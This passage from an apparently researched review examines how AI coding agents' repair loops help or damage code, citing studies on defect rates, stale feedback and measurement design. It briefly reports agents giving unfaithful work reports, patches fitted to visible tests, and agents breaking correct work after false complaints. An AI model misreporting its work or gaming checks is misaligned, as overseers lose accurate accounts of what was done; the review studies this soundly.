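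By this measure, 3.68% of 2,012 AI changes needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Among changes to the same project, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI changes as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Part of that gap may come from how people use agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, so mistakes that a reviewer would have caught in a human change could have got through. The agent that made the original change also made 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes, and some of these may be further steps in a job that a developer was doing with the agent in small pieces. Larger changes also needed fixes more often. Within the same project, a change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing one. Even a fair comparison wouldn't show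 how often changes broke something, because a follow-up fix may mean only that the original change was incomplete.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found that developers later reverted some agents' commits less often than human commits in the same projects. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits. For Aider, another coding agent, the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%, but for OpenHands they were 1.38% and 1.03%. Developers often use Claude Code and Aider interactively and can discard bad work before committing it, which would lower the number of reverts.

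The same study took each bug fix by a human and checked who had made the previous change to the file. For Claude Code, it was the agent only 0.33 times as often as its share of commits would predict. Khosravani and Mockus treat this as evidence against the idea that AI commits introduce more defects. But the measure leaves out fixes made by agents, and in the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, humans made 27.4% of the fixes to agents' changes and 89.1% of the fixes to human ones. If the same were true here, and the agent made only a small share of a project's commits, the expected ratio would be about

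$$\frac{27.4}{89.1} \approx 0.31$$

even if agents and humans caused bugs equally often. The observed ratio is almost the same, so it is weak evidence that Claude Code causes fewer bugs.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, avoided that problem by tracing bugs regardless of who fixed them. They matched 2,275 merged AI changes with 2,275 human ones from the same Python projects and periods, then used the SZZ algorithm to find which changes had caused a later bug. AI changes caused bugs slightly less often in all four periods, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, and it was very small in that period too.

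Their version of SZZ had a precision of 0.39 in an earlier test, so about six in ten of the changes it flags may not have introduced a bug. If those errors affect AI and human changes equally, they make the two groups look more alike than they are and could hide a gap like the one Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. But they wouldn't by themselves make AI changes look better than human ones.

The studies therefore don't settle whether AI changes go wrong more often than human ones, but they make a very large difference unlikely for the changes that projects accepted in 2025. That result may reflect developers' choices as much as the agents' abilities, because developers decide which jobs to give an agent and which of its patches to merge. An agent that did more damage than a person on the same bug could still have a similar record if developers gave it easier bugs.

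## Do further rounds of repair help or harm?

A repair loop can revise the same program many times, so even a small chance of damage in each round could add up. Whether it does depends on when the loop stops. If it stops once the tests pass, later rounds change only programs that still fail. Otherwise, each extra round could also break a program that already works.

### Loops that stop at the first success

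In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran four repair tools and a plain chat loop with three low-cost models, allowing up to ten repairs per task. In every setup, most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs. In the chat loop, the first repair more than tripled the share of completed tasks and the second nearly doubled it again. The third added about a tenth, and from the seventh on the gains were 1.5% or less.

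*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) describes the same pattern for seven models, three of which gained nothing from a fourth repair. However, the useful number of rounds varies by model. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 kept improving while the others levelled off early.

Kiecker and colleagues ended each repair loop as soon as the program passed its check, so no later round could break it and their curves could not go down. The curves show when further rounds stop being worth the money, but not whether those rounds would harm a program that already works.

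### Programs that didn't stay correct

In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang removed the stopping rule and had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise each of 30 faulty Python functions three times, whether or not the function already worked. Before each revision, the model received one of six kinds of report on a set of visible tests. They did five runs for each combination of function and report type, or 900 in total. They counted a function as correct only if it also passed two sets of tests that the model never saw.

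| Report before each revision | Correct after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of failures in the current version | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Only whether the current version passed | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Details of failures in the previous version | 68.7% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| No report | 68.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

The detailed report gave the model a lead of at least 12 points in the first round, but the lead was gone after the second. The share of functions that had been correct *at some point* still rose from 82.0% to 84.7% and then 85.3%, so looking only at that share would make the extra rounds seem helpful.

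Each row covers 150 runs, so we can work out what happened in the second round. After the first round, 123 functions were correct and 27 were wrong. The second round repaired 4 of the 27 and broke 26 of the 123.

The third round slightly raised the number of correct functions, so the damage didn't keep accumulating. With the other reports, the share changed by only a few points. The researchers conclude that more rounds don't consistently help or hurt.

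### What an outdated failure report does

These runs don't allow a fair comparison of the reports. A more helpful report leads to more correct functions in the first round, so the functions at risk in the second round differ between kinds of report. Gao and colleagues therefore took one wrong and one correct version of each of 27 functions and had the model revise the same versions with each report. The model revised each version once per report and could return the code unchanged. They ran this test five times and repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

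| What the model received with a correct function | Broken by the 7B model (of 135) | Broken by the 14B model (of 135) |
|---|---|---|
| Details of test results for this version | 5 | 4 |
| Only that this version passed | 0 | 4 |
| No report | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as the outdated report | 2 | 17 |
| An outdated report on the wrong version | 12 | 34 |

One of the functions encrypts text by shifting each letter a fixed number of places. The faulty version shifted by 12 and the correct one by 4. When the smaller model received the correct version with the old failure report, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs. The inputs and expected outputs in the report were still right, but the failures it listed no longer happened.

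For the larger model, the outdated report led to 22 percentage points more damage than the current one. Of the twelve planned comparisons, only this one remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The outdated content may explain only part of the gap, because neutral text of the same length also did harm. The model changed the code in 47% of runs with the current report, 78% with the neutral text, and 81.5% with the outdated report.

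More information didn't always help repair the wrong versions either. The larger model repaired 126 of 135 without a report and 120 with the detailed one.

A loop can easily produce an outdated report, for instance if it runs the tests, edits the code and then passes on the earlier results. A user can also report a bug that the developers have already fixed. The models in this experiment are small and old, but newer agents can make a related mistake. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Farrag, 2026) found that agents in six kinds of work damaged correct results after someone falsely told them the work was faulty.

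### Ten rounds of general improvement

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) report a much steadier decline. They chose ten security-critical programs in C and Java, such as one that stores passwords, and confirmed with analysis tools and expert review that none had vulnerabilities. GPT-4o then revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of request. The researchers searched all 400 resulting versions for vulnerabilities.

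Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. The study's headline figure is a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. Since the original programs had none, that percentage must be relative to a later version.

| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code more efficient | 124 | 37 |
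| "Improve" the code, with no further detail | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

In one series of requests to make code more efficient, the model removed a bounds check from a memory function in the first round. By the seventh round, it had written its own memory manager, which used memory after freeing it.

This is weak evidence about repair because none of the requests named a flaw, and the programs had none at the start. Requests for new features also make the model write more code, and anyone who writes more code has more chances to make mistakes. Separating the effect of repeated revision from the effect of adding code would have required a comparison, such as programs with all ten features added at once. The security requests come closest to repair. They resemble false alarms about a sound program, and they led to about four vulnerabilities per program over ten rounds.

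The study also had no control group of unrevised programs. Examining the same unchanged programs ten times would have shown how many of the findings were false alarms.

The statistical test has a problem too. The paper describes a repeated-measures analysis, which follows the same programs from round to round, and gives the result as F(9, 90). The second number depends on how many programs the researchers followed. It should be 9 × 9 = 81 for ten programs over ten rounds, or 39 × 9 = 351 for all 40 series of revisions. Treating 100 measurements as if they came from 100 separate programs gives 90. Another analysis in the paper treats all 400 versions as independent, although most are edited copies of the one before. A correct test might well confirm a rise from 2.1 to 6.2, but it couldn't show that revision caused it.

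### Similar experiments with newer models

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 24 Python and Java programs that came with tests. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of request, which made 96 chains of revisions. In 43.7% of the chains, a security scanner found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start. The share was highest for feature requests, at 52.8%, and lowest for security requests, at 28.6%.

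The shares for each request are approximate. With 24 chains per request, 28.6% would be 6.9 chains, and the four shares average 41.0% rather than 43.7%. Either the groups differed in size or some of the figures are wrong. But both studies found the most trouble with feature requests and the least with security requests.

Chen and colleagues then ran the design on three other models, this time counting only serious vulnerabilities:

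| Model | Chains that ended with more | Average change per program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.5% | +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | −0.13 |

The average hardly moved, so some programs must have improved while others got worse. The share of chains that got worse doesn't show net harm without the share that got better.

The same caution applies to a second measure, in which Claude Opus 4.5 counted reliability problems such as unfinished functions. It found more problems at the end than at the start in 42.5% to 52.5% of chains, but the average number fell for two of the three models. If a reviewer's count varies by chance, many unchanged programs would also seem worse on a second reading.

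These models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have repeated the ten-round experiment on models released in 2026. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that newer models write safer code, although every model family still produces some code that works but isn't secure. The GPT-4o figures are therefore probably too high for current models. Some recent models still do worse under other kinds of repeated change. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), correctness fell over successive change requests, by amounts ranging from 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano to 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. In BOBA-Bench, which did use models from 2026, repeatedly rejecting the models' work continued to produce repairs for eight rounds, with most of the gain in the first four.

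### Loops with a specific complaint

Agyekum and Santos (2026) describe *Does Fixing Break Security?* as a conceptual replication of the study by Shukla and colleagues, but their loop is much closer to repair than the one in that study. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configuration files for cloud services. A checker compared each file with a set of security rules, and the model received the list of errors and tried again, up to five times.

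In 13.8% of 5,968 runs, at least one rule failed after passing earlier, or 3.3% under a stricter count. The counts differ because one rule can apply to several parts of a file. If a repair removes the encryption from one of a file's two storage areas, only the first count includes this, so the strict count misses some real damage. Many runs also had few repairs that could go wrong. As a share of repairs rather than runs, the figures are 24.8% and 5.2%.

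Repairs that made a passing rule fail changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other repairs. The repair loop later corrected 36.6% of these new failures, usually in the next round.

The files improved overall, passing 73.2% of checks at first, 83.1% after three repairs, 83.4% after four and 82.6% after five. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third repair. That saves money, but the small drop after the fifth doesn't prove that it did harm. A run ended once its file passed every check, so the later averages cover fewer, harder files.

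A specific list also helped in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 2026 coding assistants. The assistants had written login systems that lacked protections such as limits on password guessing. The researchers gave them official security guidelines and asked them to list which points the code didn't meet, then fix those. This extra round produced more complete protection than including the guidelines in the original request. The login systems had real gaps to fill, unlike the programs in the GPT-4o experiment by Shukla and colleagues.

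Whether further rounds help also depends on how much of the code a repair has to change. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that later rounds could improve a repair and undo earlier mistakes when the guidance was specific and the edit stayed local. When a repair touched several files, later rounds often dealt with side effects instead of the original vulnerability.

### When another round pays

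Farrag's review figures can be used to estimate the value of a second round, and they imply a repair rate of about 92%. Only 28.9% of the edits to wrongly rejected programs failed the tests or didn't run, so the damage rate is about 1.7% instead of the 5.9% in the earlier worst case. That raises the threshold, the share of already correct programs above which another round breaks more programs than it fixes, from about 94% to about 98%.

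Suppose 500 of 1,000 programs work. The first round repairs about 462 and breaks about 9, so 953 now work and 47 don't. If the second round breaks working programs at the same rate, it will break about 16 more. It therefore helps only if it repairs more than 16 of the remaining 47, or about 35%. The model has already missed or failed to fix most of those 47, so it will probably repair a much smaller share of them than the 92% it repaired in the first round.

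The example assumes short functions and a loop without tests, and its damage rate comes from only 121 edits. The example shows how, even with a good model, a first round of repair can clearly help while a second may help or harm.

When tests are available, the repair loop can leave passing programs alone. Another round is then worthwhile as long as the program still fails, the last few rounds have made some progress, and the test report contains information the model can use. Small models in *Feedback Over Form* (2026) often fixed errors such as an undefined variable, which the error message identifies, but seldom fixed errors where the message gave only the wrong result. Without a rule for stopping early, revision did those models more harm than good.

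### Comparing the remedies

Gao and colleagues had recorded 675 revisions of correct functions for each model. They used these to calculate how many of the broken revisions different rules would have prevented.

| Rule | Functions broken, 7B model | Functions broken, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 69 |
| Refuse outdated reports | 7 | 35 |
| Refuse outdated reports and accept "no change" as an answer | 2 | 33 |
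| Return to the last version that passed an extra set of tests | 0 | 2 |

"No change" made a difference for the smaller model because that model had sometimes replied only that it was done. The experiment had counted these replies as broken functions because they contained no code, and they accounted for five of the model's 19 failures.

Keeping a saved version prevents the most damage because it works whatever the cause of a bad edit, while each of the other rules removes only one cause. But it protects only what the tests check. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), revision broke working solutions in 1.2% of cases according to the public tests and 5.0% according to the private ones. A loop that saved whatever passed the public tests would have missed much of that damage.

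The rules can also block useful repairs, which a calculation from old recordings can't show. The researchers therefore tested all of them together in a live loop with the 7B model. The ordinary loop broke 13 of 135 correct functions and repaired 100 of 135 wrong ones. The guarded loop broke none and repaired 93. All 13 broken functions came from three tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the guard saves 13 functions for every 7 repairs it gives up when half the functions are correct at the start. It leaves more working functions than the ordinary loop as long as more than

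$$\frac{7}{7 + 13} = 35\%$$

of them were correct to begin with. However, the guarded loop also declared fewer correct functions finished, 211 compared with 219 out of 270, and so failed the standard that the researchers had set in advance.

They also failed to show a benefit on 24 real bugs from nine Python projects. They ran four larger models 288 times each, with the guard on in half of the runs, and found no significant effect. The models rarely got far enough for the guard to matter, and only 4 to 12 runs per model ended in an accepted patch. With one of the models, the guard accepted six wrong patches because its tests didn't catch them. In another 576 runs with one model, raising the limit from one revision to eight made no clear difference, but the model seldom reached the limit.

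Chen and colleagues built a stricter guard for their ten-round chains. Their system first lists the parts of a program that protect it, such as functions that check user input. It accepts a revision only if the tests pass, the scanner finds no additional serious vulnerabilities, the change is small enough and every listed protection is still there. Otherwise the model tries again with an explanation of what went wrong. If it keeps failing, the system returns to the last accepted version.

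With GPT-5 Nano, an AI reviewer found more hidden security problems at the end of 12.5% of unguarded chains and 2.1% of guarded ones, but with the guard the model completed only 77% of the requested changes. With the scanner alone, the figure was 20.8%, worse than with no guard. The researchers suggest that passing the scan led the model to make larger changes, but the difference is between 20 chains and 12, out of 96 each, and may be due to chance. In one of their examples, a model asked to simplify some code deleted the function that checked user input, and the scanner missed it.

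Stopping early is the easiest remedy, and Shukla and colleagues advise at most three rounds before a person reviews the code. But a limit only restricts how many times a model can damage the code. In the forced revisions of the 30 functions, the worst damage came in round two, within that limit.

The rule for stopping the loop matters more, and a loop can stop too soon as well as too late. Gao and colleagues applied several stopping rules to the 900 runs. When the model decided when to stop, it did so after 1.03 rounds on average, and 29.5% of the accepted functions were wrong. When the visible tests also had to pass, the loop took 1.55 rounds on average, and 2.4% of the accepted functions were wrong. The share of runs that ended with an accepted, correct function rose from 70.3% to 77.8%.

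*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. An AI reviewer comments on each proposed change, and another agent revises it until no comments remain, for at most five rounds. Revisions don't trigger a new review, because a reviewer that could always find something else might keep the loop going forever.

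For code with good tests, saving the last version that passed and stopping when the tests pass should prevent most of the harm with little extra work. Prose has no such tests, so choosing which draft to keep depends on a judgement that may be wrong. A writer can still keep every draft, tell the model which complaints it has already dealt with, and give it the option of making no changes.

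## How to measure what a repair loop improves

No single study so far is enough to decide between the three explanations. Each measured only one or two side effects, and the studies used different programs, models and prompts. A better test would start every repair from the same program, change only what the model is told, and record every way the repair can go wrong.

### Four results for each repair

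| Result | What it means | Main way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint closed | The reported failure no longer happens | Rerun the input in the complaint |
| Cause removed | No input triggers the flaw any more | Variant inputs and hidden tests |
| New flaw near the edit | Something that worked now fails, in a function that contains the cause or the symptom | Comparison with the unpatched program and a reference fix |
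| New flaw elsewhere | Something that worked now fails in any other part of the program | Hidden tests of the whole program and blind human review |

In the weather example, the guard closes the complaint without removing its cause. The length rule removes the cause but adds a flaw near the edit.

Researchers have to test whether the original flaw is fixed, because an agent's own report may be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edited the code and said it had solved the problem. The problem was still there, and the user found out only by checking.

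Checking whether a repair removed the cause of a flaw requires inputs that reach the flaw by routes other than the one reported. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a bug that affected two related functions, `replace_unnamed_groups` and `simplify_regex`. One agent corrected only `replace_unnamed_groups`. A hidden test of that function alone would have passed even though `simplify_regex` still had the bug.

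A flaw counts as new only if the unpatched program and the reference fix produce the same output and the patched program produces a different one. PatchBench's scores leave out the comparison with the unpatched program.

When there is no reference fix, researchers have only the unpatched program to compare with. Sarker and Lahiri measured how well that works on 251 patches they had deliberately spoiled and 134 sound ones. Running the patched programs on harmless inputs and watching for crashes caught 6% of the spoiled patches. Comparing their behaviour with the unpatched program's caught 64%, but it also flagged 18% of the sound patches. If a share $d$ of all patches does damage, this comparison flags a share of

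$$0.64\,d + 0.18\,(1-d).$$

It would flag 18% of patches if none did damage and about 23% if one in ten did. If you know both error rates, you can calculate $d$ from the flagged share, provided the rates hold for the new patches. They may not, because Sarker and Lahiri broke their patches with small changes, such as reversing a condition, and a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

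Human reviewers shouldn't know what the model was told, and they need rules for what counts as a flaw. The rules in *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs that agents report, can be a useful starting point. Under these rules, a report doesn't count if the faulty code was added after the version under review, or if the behaviour was never a bug. A wrong line number or exaggerated severity doesn't disqualify a report that identifies a real defect. To apply these rules to repairs, a reviewer would name an input and the wrong result the patched program gives, then check that the unpatched program handles that input correctly.

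### Why a single net score misleads

Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, gave agents files with about nine violations of style rules each and asked for a repair. They then ran the style checker and the project's tests again. A repair that failed a test scored 0. Otherwise the score was

$$\max\left(\frac{\text{resolved} - \text{new}}{\text{original}},\ 0\right).$$

The score sets every negative value to zero, so a harmful repair scores the same as a useless one. For a file with nine violations, an agent scores 0 if it changes nothing, if it resolves five and adds five, or if it resolves all nine and adds forty.

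Sonwane and colleagues also report the share of violations resolved and an "error ratio", which is the number of unresolved and new violations divided by the original number. One minus this ratio is the net score before negative values become zero, so we can see what the published score leaves out:

| Language and model | Violations resolved | New violations per original one | Net result before negatives become 0 | Published score |
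|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.2% | 0.34 | +62% | 57.0% |
| Python, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.6% | 0.08 | +63% | 61.2% |
| C++, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 1.86 | −113% | 35.6% |
| Java, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 5.01 | −422% | 27.3% |

In Python, the two models have similar net results, but Gemini resolved far more violations than the other model and added about four times as many new ones. In Java, the average repair left about five violations for every original one. The score is still positive because it counts successful repairs in full and harmful ones as zero. A few files with hundreds of new violations could produce that average.

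The five models also had oddly similar error ratios on Java, between 5.17 and 5.46, although they resolved between 64% and 81% of the violations. Part of the ratio may therefore come from how the checker counts rather than from what the agents did. Rerunning the checker on unedited files would show how much.

Even a score that can go negative will miss damage when a model breaks as many programs as it fixes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote programs for 116 competition problems, and the same model or another one revised them without running any code. Claude Opus 4.7's programs passed 91.4% of the time both before and after it revised them, because it fixed three and broke three. When GPT-5.5 revised Claude's programs, it also fixed three but broke 13.

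### An experiment with planted flaws

Researchers could put several flaws into each program and tell the model about only one. Because they would know where each flaw is, they could check whether the model also repairs the ones it wasn't told about.

1. Take programs with thorough tests and plant four flaws in each. Write separate hidden tests for each flaw.
2. Save a copy of the program, with its files, history and installed software.
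3. Start every run from that copy, and change only the message to the model.
4. Record the four results for the flagged flaw, and count how many of the other planted flaws are gone.

Sonwane and colleagues planted some of their bugs by asking a model to spoil a correct patch and keeping only the versions that were wrong. The flaws also have to be separate. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs and fix them, checked that each bug's hidden tests pointed to a single root cause. For each of 50 sampled bugs, a majority of four human reviewers agreed that they did. *SWE-sweep* also checked for conflicts between bugs in the same project and kept the largest set that could coexist.

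The starting code must be identical in every comparison because the same patch can be right in one program and harmful in another. In one project used by Jin and colleagues, an agent correctly fixed a bug when the developers' earlier fixes were in place. When the agent worked on its own earlier code, several tests that had passed failed after the fix. Its patch for the previous bug contained only a throwaway script that reproduced that bug. Gao and colleagues avoided differences in starting code by giving the model the same saved versions with every kind of report.

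The agent must also have no access to the hidden tests. Cuadron and Gupta save the agent's work before adding any hidden files to the workspace, then grade a copy and delete that copy. When they left earlier tests in the project, the tests revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on, but this helped about equally on agent-written and human-written code. A leak in only one arm of an experiment would distort the comparison much more.

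### What each view predicts

The experiment has five arms, which differ in what the model receives:

| What the model receives | If loops aim at the complaint | If unchecked work is to blame | If revising sound work is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint alone | Many complaints closed with the cause still there | New flaws where the agent ran no suitable test | New flaws in code that needed no change |
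| The complaint and the full goal | More causes removed | Little change | More edits and more new flaws |
| The complaint and the checks at risk | Little change, or patches fitted to those checks | Far fewer new flaws | Fewer new flaws only where the checks reach |
| A false complaint | Damage near the place it names | Little damage if the agent can test the claim | About as much damage to sound code as after a true complaint |
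| A request to edit, with no complaint | Fewer new flaws than with a complaint | As many new flaws for edits of the same size | As many new flaws as with a complaint, or more |

The full goal should describe what the program is for and how it should behave, without hinting at where the flaw is. Otherwise a better result could come from that hint rather than the wider target. The other arms need neutral text of the same length, because extra text alone can do harm, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

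The tests that cover the code the agent is likely to change should be separate from the hidden tests used for grading. If new flaws disappear from the behaviour the first set covers but remain in similar behaviour that only the hidden tests cover, the agent has probably fitted its patch to the first set.

A repair can introduce new flaws elsewhere because the model edited code that needed no change, or because a necessary edit broke something that depended on it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by undoing one block of the patch at a time, as Goel and colleagues did, and checking whether the new flaw goes away while the repair still works. If so, the edit was unnecessary, which supports the view that new flaws come from revising sound work. A broken dependency better fits the view that they come from leaving work unchecked.

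More than one explanation can be right, so the experiment would mainly show how much each contributes to the problem for a given model and kind of program.

### An invented result

Suppose the researchers run the experiment on 100 programs. When the model is given only the complaint, it closes 90 complaints and removes the causes of 60, and new flaws appear elsewhere in 12 programs. When it is asked only to edit, without a complaint, new flaws appear elsewhere in 3.

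The gap between closure and cure is

$$90 - 60 = 30 \text{ programs},$$

so a third of the closed complaints hide a flaw that is still there. *SpecBench* measures something similar with its difference between visible and hidden pass rates. The number of new flaws attributable to the complaint is

$$12 - 3 = 9 \text{ per 100 programs}.$$

If the programs are independent, the 95% interval for the difference of 9 is about 2 to 16, so even a fairly large difference is uncertain with 100 programs.

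Subtracting the new flaws elsewhere from the causes removed would give a net score of 48. A model that removed 48 causes and introduced no new flaws would get the same score, although most users would want to know which model they had.

The other arms help explain the 30 and the 9. If the full goal raised the number of causes removed from 60 to 72 while closures stayed at 90, the narrow target would account for 12 of the 30 missed causes. The model would still miss the other 18 with the wider target, probably because it couldn't find or correct them. If the list of checks at risk cut the new flaws elsewhere from 12 to 5, checking could prevent most of that damage.

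How much the model edited determines whether the 3 new flaws without a complaint count against the view that revising sound work causes new flaws. Suppose the model changed all 100 programs after a complaint but only 20 without one. It would then have added a flaw elsewhere in 12% of the programs it changed after a complaint and 15% of those it changed without one. The complaint would have made the model edit more programs, but an edited program would have been no more likely to gain a flaw. Researchers should therefore report new flaws per program, per edited program and per changed line.

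### Parts that researchers have already run

*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) compares repairs with and without a complaint. Five agents worked on software that they could test in a browser, given either an open-ended request or a description of the bug and the expected behaviour. They passed 35.0% to 51.5% of tasks with the open-ended request and 96.0% to 96.5% with the description. The median number of lines that GPT-5.6 Luna changed was 49 with the open-ended request and 13 with the description. A request without a complaint may therefore lead to more editing than a precise complaint does, which is the opposite of what happens in the invented example. A pass rate doesn't show what the extra changes broke.

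The most thorough test of false complaints is *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, which has 365 tasks. In each task, the agent first had work that the researchers had verified as correct, and then someone blamed that work for a later problem. The agent couldn't reach the systems with the facts that would have settled the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. The researchers measured damage by replaying a fixed set of events on the final result. In one task, 60 secure connections to a website all succeed if the agent keeps a certificate setting and all fail if it removes it.

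Among 14 models, false accusations led to damage in 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 and 60.1% for MiniMax M2.7. GPT-5.6 Sol did damage in 48.2% of runs, far above the 7.0% of repair rounds in which it broke a test after false alarms in BOBA-Bench. The accusations put more pressure on the agent than those false alarms did and invited destructive changes such as deleting a setting, so the effect of a false complaint depends heavily on the complaint. When the researchers told two of the models to require new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, the share of damaging runs fell from 41.9% to 13.2%.

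Gloaguen and colleagues varied how easily an agent could check a complaint about a bug that the developers had already fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65.0% of cases when it had the project's history and a working setup for running tests, but in only 50.0% without them. This supports the view that agents make some unneeded edits because they lack the means to check the complaint. More reasoning effort made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

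These experiments used different models and starting programs, so their figures can't simply be copied into the table of predictions. The experiments do show that each arm is practical to run.

### What can distort the counts

Researchers may find some flaws only because they looked harder in one place. Farrag examined all 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected after explaining the fault and proposing a fix, and found 39 more with real defects. Most programs that no model had rejected got no such check, so some of them may have had defects too. In a repair experiment, reviewers should search equally hard in every arm and also examine untouched copies of the starting programs. Any flaw they report as new in an untouched copy is a false alarm.

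Counting only planted flaws can also make a harmful revision look harmless. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), models revised the checklists that AI judges use to grade reports. In one series, Claude Opus deleted an open-ended question that it called "the vague completeness check". The judges still caught all 60 planted flaws, but the share of unplanned omissions they caught fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another.

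Xiang and colleagues used problems published after both models' training data ended, to rule out memorised fixes. A newly planted flaw has no published fix, but the model may still remember the original program. Shen and colleagues rewrite the code around the flaw, which makes that memory less useful.

A test can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. *Unlocking Model Potentials* describes a patch to the plotting library matplotlib that changed only its colour code but failed a test involving another library. In Farrag's replication, many correct programs failed their own tests on a busy computer because the original study's software counted start-up time towards its time limit. Running every test several times on both the unpatched program and the reference fix before the experiment starts would identify most of these unreliable tests.

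A model used as a judge may share the fixer's blind spots, as the GPT models did in BOBA-Bench. Farrag therefore used judges from other companies to decide whether reviewers had correctly explained a bug. Farrag tested them on 30 genuine explanations and 30 rewritten to blame a line that didn't cause the bug, and they got all 60 right. Gloaguen and colleagues' judge was less accurate, with a precision of 80.5% and a recall of 75.0% against human labels. If the judge can tell which arm a patch came from, its errors may also differ between arms.

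Results from the same program or project tend to be alike, so many runs can amount to little evidence. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models, three times each. The three runs always agreed. If $n$ results come in groups of $m$ and have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, they are worth about

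$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Here that is 72/3 = 24, as the study notes. In the invented example, suppose the 100 programs came from 20 projects with five programs each and a correlation of 0.5. They would be worth about 33 independent programs, and the interval for the 9 attributable flaws would run from about −3 to 21. The experiment could no longer show that the complaint did any harm.

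Comparing the same program across conditions makes better use of the data. Xiang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where two conditions gave different results. When GPT-5.5 revised Claude's programs, it broke 13 and fixed 3. If breaking and fixing were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Adding more projects usually helps more than rerunning the same ones.

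### Essays and arguments

A text has no test suite, but researchers can plant flaws in it. *FLAWS* (2025) altered passages in scientific papers so that they undermined a chosen claim. It also used a model to screen out errors that were too obvious, aiming to keep those that a reviewing model would find less than about 20% of the time.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) comes close to comparing a complaint with a plain request to edit. The researchers planted errors in written answers, such as a swapped name or a reversed cause and effect. They prepared complaints at three levels of detail: some gave the correction, some described the error without correcting it, and some said only that the answer was wrong. When the complaint described the error without correcting it, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted error in 90.9% of answers, compared with 81.7% without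 any feedback.

These figures mostly measure whether the revision resolved the complaint. To test whether it also removed the cause, evaluators should plant an error that affects several passages. For example, an essay might misstate a survey result in its second paragraph, repeat it in a table and rely on it in the conclusion, while the complaint quotes only the second paragraph. The revision removes the cause only if it corrects the error in all three places.

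In prose, too, an accepted edit may not have fixed the fault. *PatchWrite* (2026) plants faults in scientific manuscripts and records separately whether the system accepted an edit and whether the fault was gone. Changing the instructions got more of one model's edits accepted, but some of the accepted edits had not fixed the fault.

To find new flaws, researchers could list a text's sound claims, its qualifications and the reasons for each claim before anyone revises it. Readers who don't know the complaint would then check whether each item is still there. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a simpler version for multiple-choice questions. It gave three models a list of writing errors to correct, then counted the questions that had no errors left, two or more errors, or a new error. The models left some errors in place and added others.

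Measuring what a repair loop improves still requires human readers. In *KLEAR* (2026), a project that rewrites Korean test questions, 301 questions had passed every check by a model, but human readers found defects in 49 of them (16.3%). Revision guided by the readers made 35 of the 49 usable. The researchers discarded the other 14, 8 of which had a defect that the revision had introduced.

Another method is to have a model make an edit and then reverse it, which requires neither a reference text nor a list of claims. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference points to a mistake in one of the two edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) uses this method in a benchmark of 2,125 edits across 52 fields of work. Some edits couldn't be reversed, and some differences came from the software that compared the documents, so the benchmark's builders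 had to review the worst results. The method also misses any damage that the second edit happens to undo. A repair is meant to change the text permanently, so the comparison would have to be limited to the passages that the complaint gave no reason to change.
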